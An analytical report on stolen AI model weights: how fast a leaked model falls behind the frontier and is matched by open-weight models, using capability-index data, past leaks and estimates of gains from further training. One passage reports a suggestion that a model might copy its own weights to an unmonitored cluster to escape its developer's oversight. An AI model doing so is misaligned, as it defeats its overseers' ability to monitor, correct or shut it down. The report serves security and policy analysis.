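# How long a stolen AI model matters: its loss of value against the falling cost of matching it

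## What a leaked model is and the two changes that follow

A large AI model, of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude, consists mostly of numbers called weights, which determine how the model turns an input (a question, a page of code, an image) into an output. The weights are set by training, in which computers run the model over enormous quantities of text and other data and repeatedly adjust the weights to improve its predictions. Developers measure this effort as training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used. RAND (2024), an American research organisation that studied how to protect weights, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models.

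Post-training is a set of further training rounds after the main run. These rounds shape or extend what the model can do, including how well it follows instructions, uses tools and works through long problems, and they also shape which requests it refuses. Inference is running the finished model to get answers or actions from it. It costs very little per use. RAND estimated in 2024 that it cost under half a cent per thousand tokens, a token being a word or a piece of one. The frontier is the group of most capable models in existence at a given date, so a model drops out of it once enough better ones appear.

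Weights attract thieves because they hold the result of everything spent on training a model and can be copied. A competitor needs chips, data, algorithmic know-how and people to build a frontier model from nothing. According to RAND, an attacker with a copy of the weights needs only enough computing power for inference and the architecture, the fixed network layout that the weights fit into. The attacker might be able to infer the architecture from the weights. Frontier weights run to terabytes, so they are harder to steal unnoticed than a few files of source code, but they still fit on a handful of ordinary disks.

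### How weights get out

A model has leaked once its weights have left the developer's control, which can happen in two ways. In a theft by one actor, an intelligence service or a criminal group copies the weights and keeps them, and no one else knows, possibly not even the developer. In a publication, someone puts the weights on the internet, where anyone with a fast connection and enough disk space can download them. A thief can publish the weights later, but publication cannot be undone.

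A deliberate open release makes a model's weights available to the same wide public as a leak does. Such models are usually called open-weight, meaning that the public can download their weights (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). The Chinese company Moonshot, for instance, unveiled its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026 and put the full weights online on 27 July, according to HaystackID's *DoorDash AI inquiry turns model selection into a governance test*. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, concluded that China deliberately uses open-weight distribution, backed by state policy and capital, to make other countries dependent. A developer that releases its own weights can first test the model and decide whether to accept the consequences. A leak takes that decision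 away, and it may well involve a model that the developer had chosen to hold back. Open releases also provide a baseline for judging what a theft gains, because a would-be thief can already get those models for free.

In distillation, a competitor trains its own model on the outputs of someone else's model without obtaining that model's weights. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), this yields powerful capabilities in a fraction of the time and cost.

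Nobody can reliably recall weights once they are out. A developer that serves a model from its own computers can monitor how customers use it, close accounts, fix faults and switch the model off. It can do none of this to a copy on somebody else's machine, and the holder can alter that copy, for example by training away its refusals. A court can order a website to take down a file and the police can seize a disk, but neither can show that no other copies exist. A quiet theft by one actor is in principle easier to undo than a publication, because there are fewer holders, but in practice undoing it would take the thief's cooperation. RAND concludes that once a model is public, securing particular copies of it no longer has any value.

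### Going stale and being matched

Two claims suggest that a stolen model matters less over time, even if the leak is permanent. One is that the gap between the stolen model and the best one grows, because the developer and its rivals keep training better models. The other is that the cost of building a model exactly as good as the stolen one soon falls for everyone, so the thief only got early what it would have had anyway. These changes have a common cause, but they can lead to different conclusions about how much the same theft matters.

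*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives a simple formal account of the common cause. The paper later appeared in the proceedings of the annual AAAI conference on AI as Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025). It adapts a 2020 argument by Aaron Tucker, Markus Anderljung and Allan Dafoe about what follows when developers need less data for the same result, and applies it to money and computing power.

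The model starts with a developer who spends an amount i, in dollars, on training. Hardware prices convert the money into a compute budget b, in operations:

b = f_h(i)

Algorithms then convert the compute budget into performance p, provided that there is enough data:

p = f_a(b)

Substituting the first equation into the second makes performance a function of money alone:

p = f_a(f_h(i)) = f_c(i)

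The authors call f_c compute investment efficiency, or compute efficiency for short. As chips get cheaper for a given amount of work, f_h rises. As researchers find better training methods, f_a rises. Both increases raise f_c, so the same investment buys more performance at time t + 1 than at time t.

Performance in this account is a metric, such as a language model's error in predicting text that was not in its training data. A capability is something the model can do, such as solving coding problems. Performance improves smoothly, but capabilities may appear abruptly and are harder to predict. The account therefore assumes that a model acquires some "Capability X" when its performance passes a certain threshold.

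As f_c rises, reaching a given level of performance takes less investment, so more actors can afford it. This is the access effect. One example from the paper is an image classifier with 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, which cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021. A given investment also buys better performance. This is the performance effect, and it applies to the richest developer as much as to anyone.

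On a graph of performance against investment, the access effect is the curve's shift to the left and the performance effect is its shift upwards. These are the same movement measured in two directions, so on this model the frontier also advances when old capabilities become cheap, though not necessarily at a similar pace. If the curve is steep, a small leftward shift comes with a large upward one, but if it is nearly flat, the cost of old capabilities can fall sharply while the frontier barely advances. The two rates need separate estimates because Pilz and colleagues make no claim about the slope, and their graphs are purely conceptual.

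### Three actors and a thief

Pilz and colleagues imagine three kinds of actor to show who obtains a capability and when. A large compute investor spends heavily to advance the frontier. A secondary actor, such as a company that builds AI into its products, has a moderate budget and does not try to lead. A compute-limited actor is an individual, a small collaborative project or an academic group. At t = 0, none of them can train a model with Capability X. The large investor can at t = 1, the secondary actor at t = 2 and the compute-limited actor at t = 3.

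The paper gives no dollar figures, so the ones in this example are invented. The three actors can spend $100 million, $10 million and $1 million. A model with Capability X costs $1 billion to train at t = 0, and the cost falls tenfold with every step. Each actor gets the capability when the cost falls to its budget. By t = 3, the large investor's $100 million buys a model that would have cost $10 billion at t = 1. In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz's summary for non-specialists, the large investor has already reached a more dangerous Capability Y by the time the secondary actor reaches X. Heim and Pilz call the time between a capability's first appearance and its reproduction by many lower-resource groups the critical period, and they expect it usually to be short.

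If the individual steals the large investor's weights at t = 1, they get Capability X two steps early. If the secondary actor steals them, it gets Capability X one step early. A second company with $100 million to spend would save money but no time, because it could have trained such a model itself at t = 1. The time saved therefore depends on who steals the weights. None of these thieves would get Capability Y, because the large investor had not yet trained a model that could do Y.

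This picture depends on three assumptions, which the paper states and later relaxes. The first is that everyone's spending stays constant, but spending has risen. The paper cites a thirtyfold increase in AI companies' investment between 2013 and 2021, and training costs of about $4.6 million for GPT-3 in 2020 and reportedly up to $100 million for GPT-4 in 2023. When the leaders raise their spending faster than everyone else, the frontier moves further than it would from the performance effect alone, and a stolen model falls behind sooner.

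The second assumption is that everyone benefits equally from better efficiency. In reality frontier developers increasingly keep their methods to themselves, and some of them design their own chips. Followers' costs then fall more slowly than the leaders' costs do. This weakens the claim that anyone can soon build an equal model, at least for the word "soon". (The authors also discuss ceilings on performance, which work in the followers' favour.)

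The third assumption, that actors have only the models they train themselves, bears directly on theft. Pilz and colleagues relax it by considering paid access over the internet, public release of the weights (as with Meta's Llama 2 in July 2023) and industrial espionage. They describe publishing an advanced model's weights as an immediate and irreversible diffusion of its capabilities. In a short paragraph on espionage, they write that competitors, states or major terrorist groups may try to steal the weights, harming the developer's business and possibly society. They do not work out how a theft would change the dates in their diagram.

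### What the thief wants

Whether a stolen model's ageing matters depends on what someone wants it for. A model has relative value to the extent that rivals have something weaker. Pilz and colleagues point to algorithmic trading and litigation, where one side gains only by doing better than the other and a slight edge can bring outsized rewards. In such contests, the second-best model may be worth very little. Absolute value is what a model can do regardless of what others have. If a model can guide an amateur through making a pathogen, it can still do so after a better model comes out.

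As a stolen model becomes outdated, it loses value relative to newer models, but its absolute value stays about the same. As matching it becomes cheaper, the stolen model remains just as capable, but the theft matters less because more people could have had the same capability without it. This offers little reassurance to anyone worried about misuse, since the danger would have come even without the theft.

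The two kinds of value are not fully separate. Pilz and colleagues suggest that frontier developers may be able to use their better models for defence, by finding software vulnerabilities before weaker models can exploit them. A stolen model that is good at hacking would then achieve less over time, even though its weights had not changed. Pilz and colleagues are more doubtful about defence in biotechnology, because even a very capable model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with the help of a slightly weaker one.

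In autumn 2026, Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House's China committee, wrote to five AI companies that theft of an advanced model by a hostile non-state actor could endanger all of humanity, and that theft by China could wipe out the American lead. Alper reported this in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, the French version of a Reuters story. The first fear is about the model's absolute value and the second about its relative value. There is no reason to expect both to fade at the same speed.

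Banerjee's undated blog post *Why Steal Model Weights?* lists motives for the theft. He admits he wrote it in a hurry, and it contains arguments but no data. It is still useful because it gives reasons both for and against several of the motives.

A rival state seeking parity wants relative value. By Banerjee's account, the weights would tell such a state little about how the developer made the model beyond its architecture. The state gets one finished model without the means of making the next, which is why its copy becomes outdated. But he acknowledges that anyone who can reach the weights has probably taken many of the algorithmic secrets too. A commenter on the post added that the weights might also reveal some of the training data.

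Banerjee sees more value in stealing an unreleased model that its developer uses internally, if that model speeds up AI research. He imagines a future system that makes research five times faster. A lagging country that ran a copy could speed up its own work by the same factor and perhaps overtake the leader. The fact that the copy will become outdated offers little protection, because by then the thief may have used it to build something better.

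Sellers depend even more on relative value, since a buyer will compare a stolen model with those it can download for free. Banerjee supposes that other states might pay $100 million or more for frontier weights, but he doubts this figure because a stolen model adds little if open-weight models are only a couple of months behind the frontier. Renting out access to a stolen model looks even less promising, because the thief would lack the developer's chips and economies of scale, and the developer could respond by releasing its best model.

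In May 2026, a group calling itself TeamPCP tried to sell source code, though not model weights, from the French developer Mistral. It asked $25,000 for nearly 450 repositories and threatened to publish them if nobody paid, according to CNews' *Хакеры взломали и украли коды двух крупных разработчиков ИИ* (2026). Mistral confirmed the breach but said that the material did not come from its core repositories. The price is no guide to what frontier weights would fetch, but the threat shows how a theft by one actor can make the material available to everyone, since a seller who finds no buyer has little reason to keep it private.

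Criminals and terrorists need a model that is good enough for the job and has had its safeguards trained away. Banerjee lists bioterrorism and weapons development among the possible uses. An old model that has passed the threshold for Capability X is enough for these purposes, even if many better ones exist. These groups may not be able to steal frontier weights themselves. RAND sorted attacks into five categories by the resources behind them and placed hackers, disgruntled employees and terrorists in the middle one, well below the best-resourced states. But the experts it interviewed generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk, so theft by a small group is plausible. Most criminals are probably more likely to download a model that somebody else has made public.

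That person could be an activist who believes that all models should be open. Banerjee considers this very unlikely, and he thinks states would avoid publishing what they steal because exposure would damage their diplomatic relations. The developer could easily show whose model it was, for example if it had trained the model to give a hidden response to a secret phrase. An activist who publishes the weights gets neither kind of value from them but gives their absolute value to everyone else. Banerjee also lists the model itself as a suspect, since it might copy its own weights to an unmonitored cluster to operate without its developer's constraints. That freedom from oversight would not lose its value when a better model appeared.

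### The public record

Very few thefts of model weights are publicly known. RAND counted at least one case, "and arguably two", in which one of the most capable models of its time had irreversibly leaked. The two were a language model from Meta in 2023 and one from Mistral in early 2024. More than two years later, Alper wrote that only a few cases of malicious actors stealing weights were known, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic had reported many instances of distillation by Chinese companies.

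Members of Congress have been trying to find out more. In April 2026 Senator Banks's office (2026) published letters asking nine companies, among other things, whether they could prevent Chinese actors from stealing their models. In July former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology, according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026). Khanna's letters to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI requested data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to get at the weights. These requests suggest that legislators do not have a reliable count either.

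The short list is weak evidence that thefts are rare. Both of RAND's cases were public leaks, which are easy to see, while a state that copies weights for its own use has every reason to keep quiet. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the attacks they knew of by highly resourced states had never become public. RAND adds that most intrusions by advanced attackers go undiscovered for years. A count of known cases would therefore understate thefts by rival states in particular. It would be a mistake to assume that such thefts never happen, but the public record offers no sound basis for estimating how often they do.

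Developers have better information about attempts on their own systems, and the steps they take to protect those systems give some indirect evidence of how seriously they take the risk. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in its IPO filing that it had delayed pre-training a new frontier base model by more than a month to strengthen its protection against the theft of weights and other intellectual property. The company also warned investors in the filing that such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors.

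## Estimating how fast a leaked model falls behind

Estimating how quickly a leaked model loses its edge requires a capability score for the model and two dates. The overtaking date is the day any developer releases a better model, and the leaked model's relative value falls from then on. The free-match date is the day an open-weight model equals the leaked one, after which anyone can download a model as capable as the thief's.

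The model doesn't become harmless at either date, since its absolute value stays about the same. If the weights go public, the leaked copy is free from the start, so the free-match date then measures how much earlier everyone got the capability than they would have through open releases.

### Placing the model on an index

A single test is a poor yardstick over several years, because weak models all score near zero on it and strong ones all score near 100%. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, deals with this by combining many benchmarks (standard sets of graded tasks) into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index or ECI. It relates each benchmark to the scale with a logistic curve, which has this general form:

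expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and s is the benchmark's slope, or how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch fits all the models and benchmarks together, inferring each benchmark's difficulty from the overlap in which benchmarks the models were tested on. Two models with no benchmark in common can therefore still be compared through other models that were tested on benchmarks from both sets.

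Epoch set the index's units arbitrarily by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful. A 10-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. When Epoch launched the index, 5 points corresponded to about a doubling of the "time horizon" measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

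A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a score. Released models usually have these already, but the developer of an unreleased model would have to run the benchmarks itself.

### When the frontier passes it

The top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering). Epoch AI calculated this rate from data as of 1 September 2026 by fitting a straight line to the scores of all reasoning models that set a record on release. The same method gives 6 points a year for the non-reasoning models that came before. An earlier Epoch AI analysis estimated about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 after. The two analyses split the data at different dates but agree closely on the recent rate, so 14 to 15 points a year is a reasonable working figure.

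The top score on the index rises in steps. GPT-4 led for 352 days from March 2023, and no later model has come close. Epoch AI counted 17 leaders from February 2024 to June 2026, and the median one stayed on top for about seven weeks. At 14 points a year, the top score rises about 2 points in that time.

Suppose someone had copied OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April 2026, the day it came out. In Epoch's September data, it scores 161.7, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 overtook it on 9 June with 162.5, 47 days after the theft. But that 0.8-point lead is smaller than the measurement error, since the 90% interval for Fable 5 runs from 159 to 166. In the earlier version of the index that Epoch used for its count of leaders, Fable 5 was slightly behind GPT-5.5 Pro, at 161.0 against 161.3. Adding new results and refitting the index reversed the order.

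The overtaking date is therefore best read as the start of a slow decline, and the size of the gap after a given time is more informative. Epoch's trend line reaches 170 on 1 January 2027, with a 90% prediction interval of 166 to 176. The stolen GPT-5.5 Pro would then be about 8 points behind the frontier, and plausibly 5 to 15. Eight points is about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If the older correspondence with METR's measure still holds, the best model would handle tasks about three times as long as the stolen one could.

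The thief gets the full seven weeks only if the theft happens on release day. The model that overtakes the stolen one is often the developer's own next model. In that case, a state that stole the weights to keep up with the developer falls behind it again within weeks, whatever other companies do.

### When a free model equals it

Epoch AI estimated the open-weight lag for 1 January to 28 May 2026 by averaging the lag on each day of the period. To find each day's lag, it took the open-weight model with the highest ECI score so far and counted the days since the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better.

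Because every score is uncertain, Epoch needed a rule for "not significantly better." It resampled its benchmark results many times, recomputed the index each time, and counted an open model as having plausibly caught up if it beat the older leader in at least 5% of the resamples. This rule is lenient toward open models and gave an average lag of four months. When Epoch required the open model's central score to be strictly higher, the lag grew to six months. The average gap on the scale was 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11.

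The lag had been a little shorter before. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that it had averaged three months, or around 7 points, since January 2023.

Converting between months and points exposes a problem with the headline figure. At 14 points a year, a four-month lag is worth 4.7 points, but the measured gap was 8. Going the other way:

8 points ÷ 14 points a year = 0.57 years, or about 7 months

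The interval of 7 to 11 points converts to six to just over nine months, if open models improve at the same rate as the frontier. This is close to Epoch's stricter figure of six months and well above the four months that people usually quote. The stricter figure is the right one for judging a theft, because a thief keeps some advantage until an open model equals the stolen one.

The wait also exceeds four months because Epoch starts counting on the last day that a matched model still led, whereas a thief may have had the weights since the day it was released. The table below counts from release and covers every model that took the lead between April 2025 and February 2026. The intervals are calculated from Epoch's September scores and release dates.

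| Leading model | Released | Days until a better model | Open-weight model that equalled it | Months until then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 55 | Kimi K2.5 | 9.4 |
| o3-pro | 10 June 2025 | 58 | Kimi K2.5 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 61 | Kimi K2.6 | 8.4 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 October 2025 | 42 | Kimi K2.6 | 6.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 23 | Kimi K3 | 8.2 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 56 | Kimi K3 | 7.5 |
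| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 28 | Kimi K3 | 5.7 |

The median wait is 7.6 months. For Kimi K3, the wait is counted to 27 July 2026, when Moonshot posted the weights. GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Z.ai, passed GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro 13 days before Kimi K2.6 did, but Epoch's data do not record whether its weights were open. The table leaves out the three previous leaders, from September 2024 to March 2025, which had waits of about four, seven and four months. It also leaves out GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Fable 5, which no open model in the data had equalled by mid-August 2026. Seven to eight months from release seems a fair central estimate, but individual waits have varied by a factor of more than two.

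Much of this variation arises because open models improve in jumps. Kimi K3 alone equalled three former leaders. The stolen GPT-5.5 Pro shows how one such release can change a forecast. On 23 April 2026 the best open model, Kimi K2.6, scored 151.0, which was 10.7 points lower. At 14 points a year, open models would need about nine months to close that gap, which puts the free-match date in late January 2027. Kimi K3 then scored 157.3, leaving a gap of 4.4 points. The same calculation from 27 July gives mid-November 2026, more than two months earlier. Moonshot followed with K3.1 Pro in October, which has very good benchmark results according to the AI commentator Zvi. Anyone relying on such a forecast should redo it after every major open release.

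The estimated lag depends on the index used. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) used the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another composite of benchmarks, to find when a closed model first reached each open model's score. In June 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind GPT-5.4, the first closed model to reach its score on that index. On the ECI, GLM-5.2 is well below GPT-5.4, and its lag is about twice as long: the first closed model to reach its score was Gemini 3 Pro, almost seven months earlier. There is no obvious way to tell which index is more accurate, so the lag is more uncertain than Epoch's confidence intervals suggest.

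### The LLaMA and miqu leaks

The two public leaks that RAND counted are old enough to compare with what followed, but they date from a period when frontier AI advanced at less than half its present rate.

Meta announced its LLaMA models on 24 February 2023 and offered the weights to approved researchers. Within about a week, copies were circulating on file-sharing networks. Epoch scores the largest version, LLaMA-65B, at 109.7 and GPT-4, which OpenAI released on 14 March, at 126.2, so the leaked model was about 16 points behind the frontier almost from the start. It had little value to anyone trying to compete with OpenAI, but it gave the public a stronger model than they could otherwise download.

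That advantage lasted until 18 July 2023, when Meta released Llama 2-70B with a score of 113.6. No open model in Epoch's data had passed LLaMA-65B before then. The free-match date was 144 days after LLaMA's announcement and about four and a half months after the leak. Scores from this period are imprecise and the two models' 90% intervals overlap widely, so it is safer to say that Llama 2-70B equalled LLaMA-65B than that it beat it.

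Mistral's leak is harder to place because Epoch gives the leaked model no score. The model, called miqu, appeared online in late January 2024, and Mistral's chief executive confirmed that it was an older model of the company's. We can bracket its score by assuming that it was at least as good as Mixtral 8x7B (118.0), which Mistral had already released openly, and no better than Mistral Large (121.0), which the company launched on 26 February. On that assumption, the free-match date was no later than 17 April 2024, eleven weeks after the leak, when Mistral released Mixtral 8x22B with a score of 121.2. If miqu was no better than Mixtral 8x7B, the public already had a free match when it leaked.

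These periods are short, but free models would probably take longer to surpass a model leaked today from a company that keeps its best models closed. In both cases, the developer itself published the better free model. Meta and Mistral were already giving away strong models, so the leaks gave the public early access to something the companies would soon have released anyway. If someone leaked OpenAI's or Anthropic's best model, the public would have to wait for another company to match it. The leaders in the table are a better guide to that case.

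### How long a model earns money

How long a model keeps selling provides a check on these dates that doesn't rely on benchmarks. If buyers cared little about small differences in capability, a stolen model could still sell long after other models overtook it.

Recent prices suggest that selling access to a stolen model would be difficult. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, less than it had charged for Fable 5.1, and said that the new model was up to 30% faster, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Anyone selling access to a stolen copy of Fable 5.1 would from that day be competing with a better and cheaper product. They would also be competing with lower-priced models such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose standard price Zvi gives as $2 and $10, a quarter of Fable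 5.2's. The seller of a stolen model that falls between these two in capability has to set a price between theirs.

The price difference also suggests that a lead of some months is worth a lot to customers, since many pay four times as much for it. List prices are only rough evidence, because the models may use different numbers of tokens for the same job and buyers also pay for reliability and support. Zvi noted in October that Anthropic's growth had picked up again after it released Claude Opus 5.5. This is consistent with revenue depending on having the newest model, as is Anthropic's warning to investors that a pause in training could leave it behind.

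Banerjee thinks selling access to stolen weights would be unprofitable unless the model had not been public before and gave the best performance available for its price. Even then, the thief could profit only until the developer launched its own best model.

The overtaking date matters less to a company that only uses a stolen model internally, since it need not offer anyone the best product.

### Where the estimate can go wrong

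An average score can fail to show how good a model is at the one capability that matters. Epoch warns that highly specialised models may score low on the ECI despite being very capable in their field. General models also improve unevenly. Hindustan Times reports that between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, the score on a coding benchmark called FrontierSWE v2 rose from 56.3% to 69.9%, while the score on RoboDojo, in which the model controls a simulated two-armed robot, rose from 27.6% to 64.9%. A thief who had taken Fable 5.1 would have been somewhat behind in programming and very far behind in robotics. Gemini 4 Carbon still beat Fable 5.2 on a test of business workflows, so no single model led in every area.

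Epoch partly deals with this by publishing separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cyber tasks, all scaled to match the general one. A model with a general score of 155 might perform in mathematics like a model with 160. Someone worried about a particular misuse should therefore look for both dates in the relevant field, because the lags differ. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, gives about seven months on a test of reasoning about IKEA furniture assembly (September 2026) and six to seven months on cyber tasks (October 2026). Developers can also widen a lag on purpose, as Moonshot did when it made K3.1 Pro less capable of offensive cyber tasks than it could have.

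Developers can also tune models to well-known benchmarks. Epoch cites evidence that open-weight models do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, whose questions are not publicly available, and suggests that their developers may optimise more aggressively for public scores. If so, the open models in the table matched the closed ones' scores before they matched their abilities, and the true free-match dates were later. Epoch does not estimate the size of the effect. Closed developers may report flattering scores too, which Epoch tries to offset by running its own tests and collecting results from independent leaderboards. On balance, the bias probably makes open models look closer to closed ones than they are, which is another reason to prefer seven months to four.

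The method's largest gap is unreleased models. The ECI covers only models with enough published results, and leading companies sometimes hold back their best ones. Zvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* describes a recent case in which METR estimated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research about 1.9 times, and potentially up to 3 times. The estimate referred to an internal system that METR called Model 4, whereas the released Mythos 5.2 was a variant of Model 3. METR had also tested an early version of Model 3 that was stronger at AI research than the released one. Zvi considers Models 3 and 4 reasonably close in capability, so the internal lead was probably not large, but a thief inside Anthropic's network could still have taken a model that customers could not buy.

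The arithmetic is easy to adjust if one can estimate how far ahead the unreleased model is. Let k be its lead over the best public model in ECI points, and take the 8-point open-weight gap and the growth of 14 points a year from above:

time until the public frontier catches up = k / 14 years

time until a free model catches up = (k + 8) / 14 years

For a model three months ahead of the public frontier, k is 3.5, and open-weight models need almost ten months to match it. If k is zero, the first formula gives no lead, but in practice a new leader stays ahead for some weeks because the record rises in steps.

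Usually only the developer knows k, though a public announcement may give outsiders a hint, as when Google presented Gemini 4 Carbon with benchmark scores before anyone outside the company could use it. The formulas also assume that the thief merely holds the model while everyone else progresses at the usual pace. That would be false if the thief used the model to speed up its own AI research, as Banerjee imagines.

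## Counting what keeps a leaked model useful

The overtaking and free-match dates are based on the assumption that a stolen model never changes and costs nothing to run. But its holder can improve it and use it for AI research, both of which make the theft matter for longer. The holder also needs chips, gets no more updates from the developer and may have to hide, all of which make the copy less valuable. How much each factor matters depends heavily on who the thief is, and nobody has published measurements for some of these factors.

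### Improving the copy

Someone who holds the weights can train the model further, connect it to tools such as a web browser, or build a scaffold, which is software that breaks a job into steps and passes them between several runs of the model. These improvements show up on different tests, so researchers convert them into training compute to compare them. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, call the result the compute-equivalent gain, or CEG. Take a model trained with compute C, apply the enhancement and measure the new performance. Then estimate C′, the compute that a model without the enhancement would have needed to perform as well:

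CEG = C′ / C

Toolformer, for example, was a model with 6.7 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) whose makers taught it to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of facts, arithmetic and dates, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train. Its CEG on those tests was therefore above 20. These are some of the other estimates:

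| Enhancement | CEG | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost per use, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting the model to work step by step | above 9 on many benchmarks | none | 10 |
| Generating 100 answers and picking the one a trained checker rates highest | above 26 on a maths benchmark | 0.05% | 200 |
| Further training on explanations from a larger model | about 10 | 2.5% | 1 |
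| Further training on cleaned scientific text, plus a majority vote over many answers | above 6 in science, above 2,000 in maths | 10% | above 16 to above 64 |
| Training to follow instructions | above 3,900 at following instructions, none on many other language tests | 0.31% | 1 |

Most of the enhancements had a compute-equivalent gain above 5 and many were above 20, while the extra training typically cost less than 1% of the original run. Davidson and colleagues estimated these gains from published results rather than their own experiments. This usually gave them only a lower bound, and they had little confidence in any single figure. The very large values also come from narrow tests. For example, one model followed instructions as well as a model with 3,900 times the compute, but that does not imply a similar gain on other tasks.

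Developers now build most of these techniques into a model before releasing it. A thief who takes the finished model already has them, so adding their gains to the model's performance would count them twice. If the model is stolen before post-training, the thief has to supply them.

The best later measurement is of reasoning training. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025) estimated that GPT-4o would have needed about nine times its training compute to match o1, its reasoning counterpart, on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. Across several tests and pairs of models, the central estimate was about 10 times, with a range from 1 to 100. Reasoning training had probably added less than 20% to the models' training compute. About a tenth of the benchmarks showed essentially no improvement, and Epoch had to guess which ordinary model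 each reasoning model came from.

How long would a tenfold gain keep an old copy competitive? Suppose that the cost of training a model to a given level falls about fourfold a year, the rate that Toby Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, takes from Epoch. A rival with a fixed budget then needs an extra

log 10 / log 4 ≈ 1.7 years

to match the improved copy. But this holds only if the rival can't use the same method. Anyone who can apply a published technique to a stolen model can apply it to an open-weight one as well, so the free-match date stays about where it was. The better model may even gain more. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, suggest that complicated scaffolds can bring increasing returns when the underlying model is very capable.

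Only the part of the gain that the thief alone has should therefore change the dates. By the same formula, a private method worth a factor of two adds six months. No one seems to have measured how large private gains usually are. Goemans and colleagues, at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, describe one likely source, which they call asset gain. A government could combine a model with classified data, undisclosed software flaws or weapons expertise that the developer never had. They admit the size of this gain is very hard to estimate. Asset gain is a reason to allow more time for theft by a state than by a criminal group.

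For absolute value, the whole gain counts, whether or not others share it. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) shows what outsiders can do with downloaded weights. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, took Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, trained it further on a large body of code and then had it practise on coding tasks set up like its customers' own. Moonshot released K2.5 in late January 2026, and Cursor's report came out in March. On two public tests of programming skill, Composer 2 scored 61.7 (Terminal-Bench) and 73.7 (SWE-bench Multilingual), which Cursor calls comparable to the best systems. These are the company's own measurements in the one field it trained for, and it had engineers, modern chips and real coding sessions to draw on. A state or a large firm would have similar resources, but a small group of criminals would not.

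In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) used eight hours on one accelerator to raise an open-weight model's score on a set of security puzzles by more than 40% relative to its starting score. This shows that improving a model needn't take much compute, but the model was small and the puzzles came from a competition for high-school students, so the result is weak evidence of how far a frontier model would improve on hard tasks.

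A leaked model that falls just short of a dangerous capability on the day of the theft may therefore reach it later. Davidson and colleagues propose a safety buffer for this reason, with protective measures starting below the capability level known to be hazardous. The buffer matters more for weights that might leak, because the developer can't add safeguards to a leaked copy.

### Speeding up the thief's own research

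The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority*, like Banerjee, counts unreleased models that power AI research among the most valuable targets. Banerjee didn't convert his fivefold research speed-up into months, but the sum is easy. Suppose the thief is L months of ordinary research away from building an equal model. If its research runs s times as fast with the stolen copy, it covers the same ground in L/s months:

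months gained = L − L/s = L(1 − 1/s)

In the earlier case, open-weight developers need almost ten months to match the model. With L = 10 and s = 5, the thief gains eight months, because it can build its own fivefold accelerator after two months instead of ten. However large s is, the gain can't exceed L, because the thief would have had an equal research tool after L months anyway.

The developer has been using the same model all along, so in this example the thief ends up two months behind. To overtake the developer, the thief needs another advantage, such as more chips or less time spent on safety testing.

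Current speed-ups are smaller than five. METR estimated Anthropic's at 1.9, and potentially up to 3, which the formula converts to gains of 4.7 and 6.7 months. These gains are too high, because the thief's researchers already get some help from weaker models. If those models make them 1.5 times as fast (an invented figure), the stolen one multiplies their speed by only about 1.27 (1.9 / 1.5) and saves two months.

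Bottlenecks also limit how much a stolen model speeds up research. Suppose the thief spends half its research time waiting for experiments to run on scarce chips, and the model speeds up only the other half. Even if it made that half five times as fast, the whole process would be only 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/5) ≈ 1.7 times as fast, a gain of four months.

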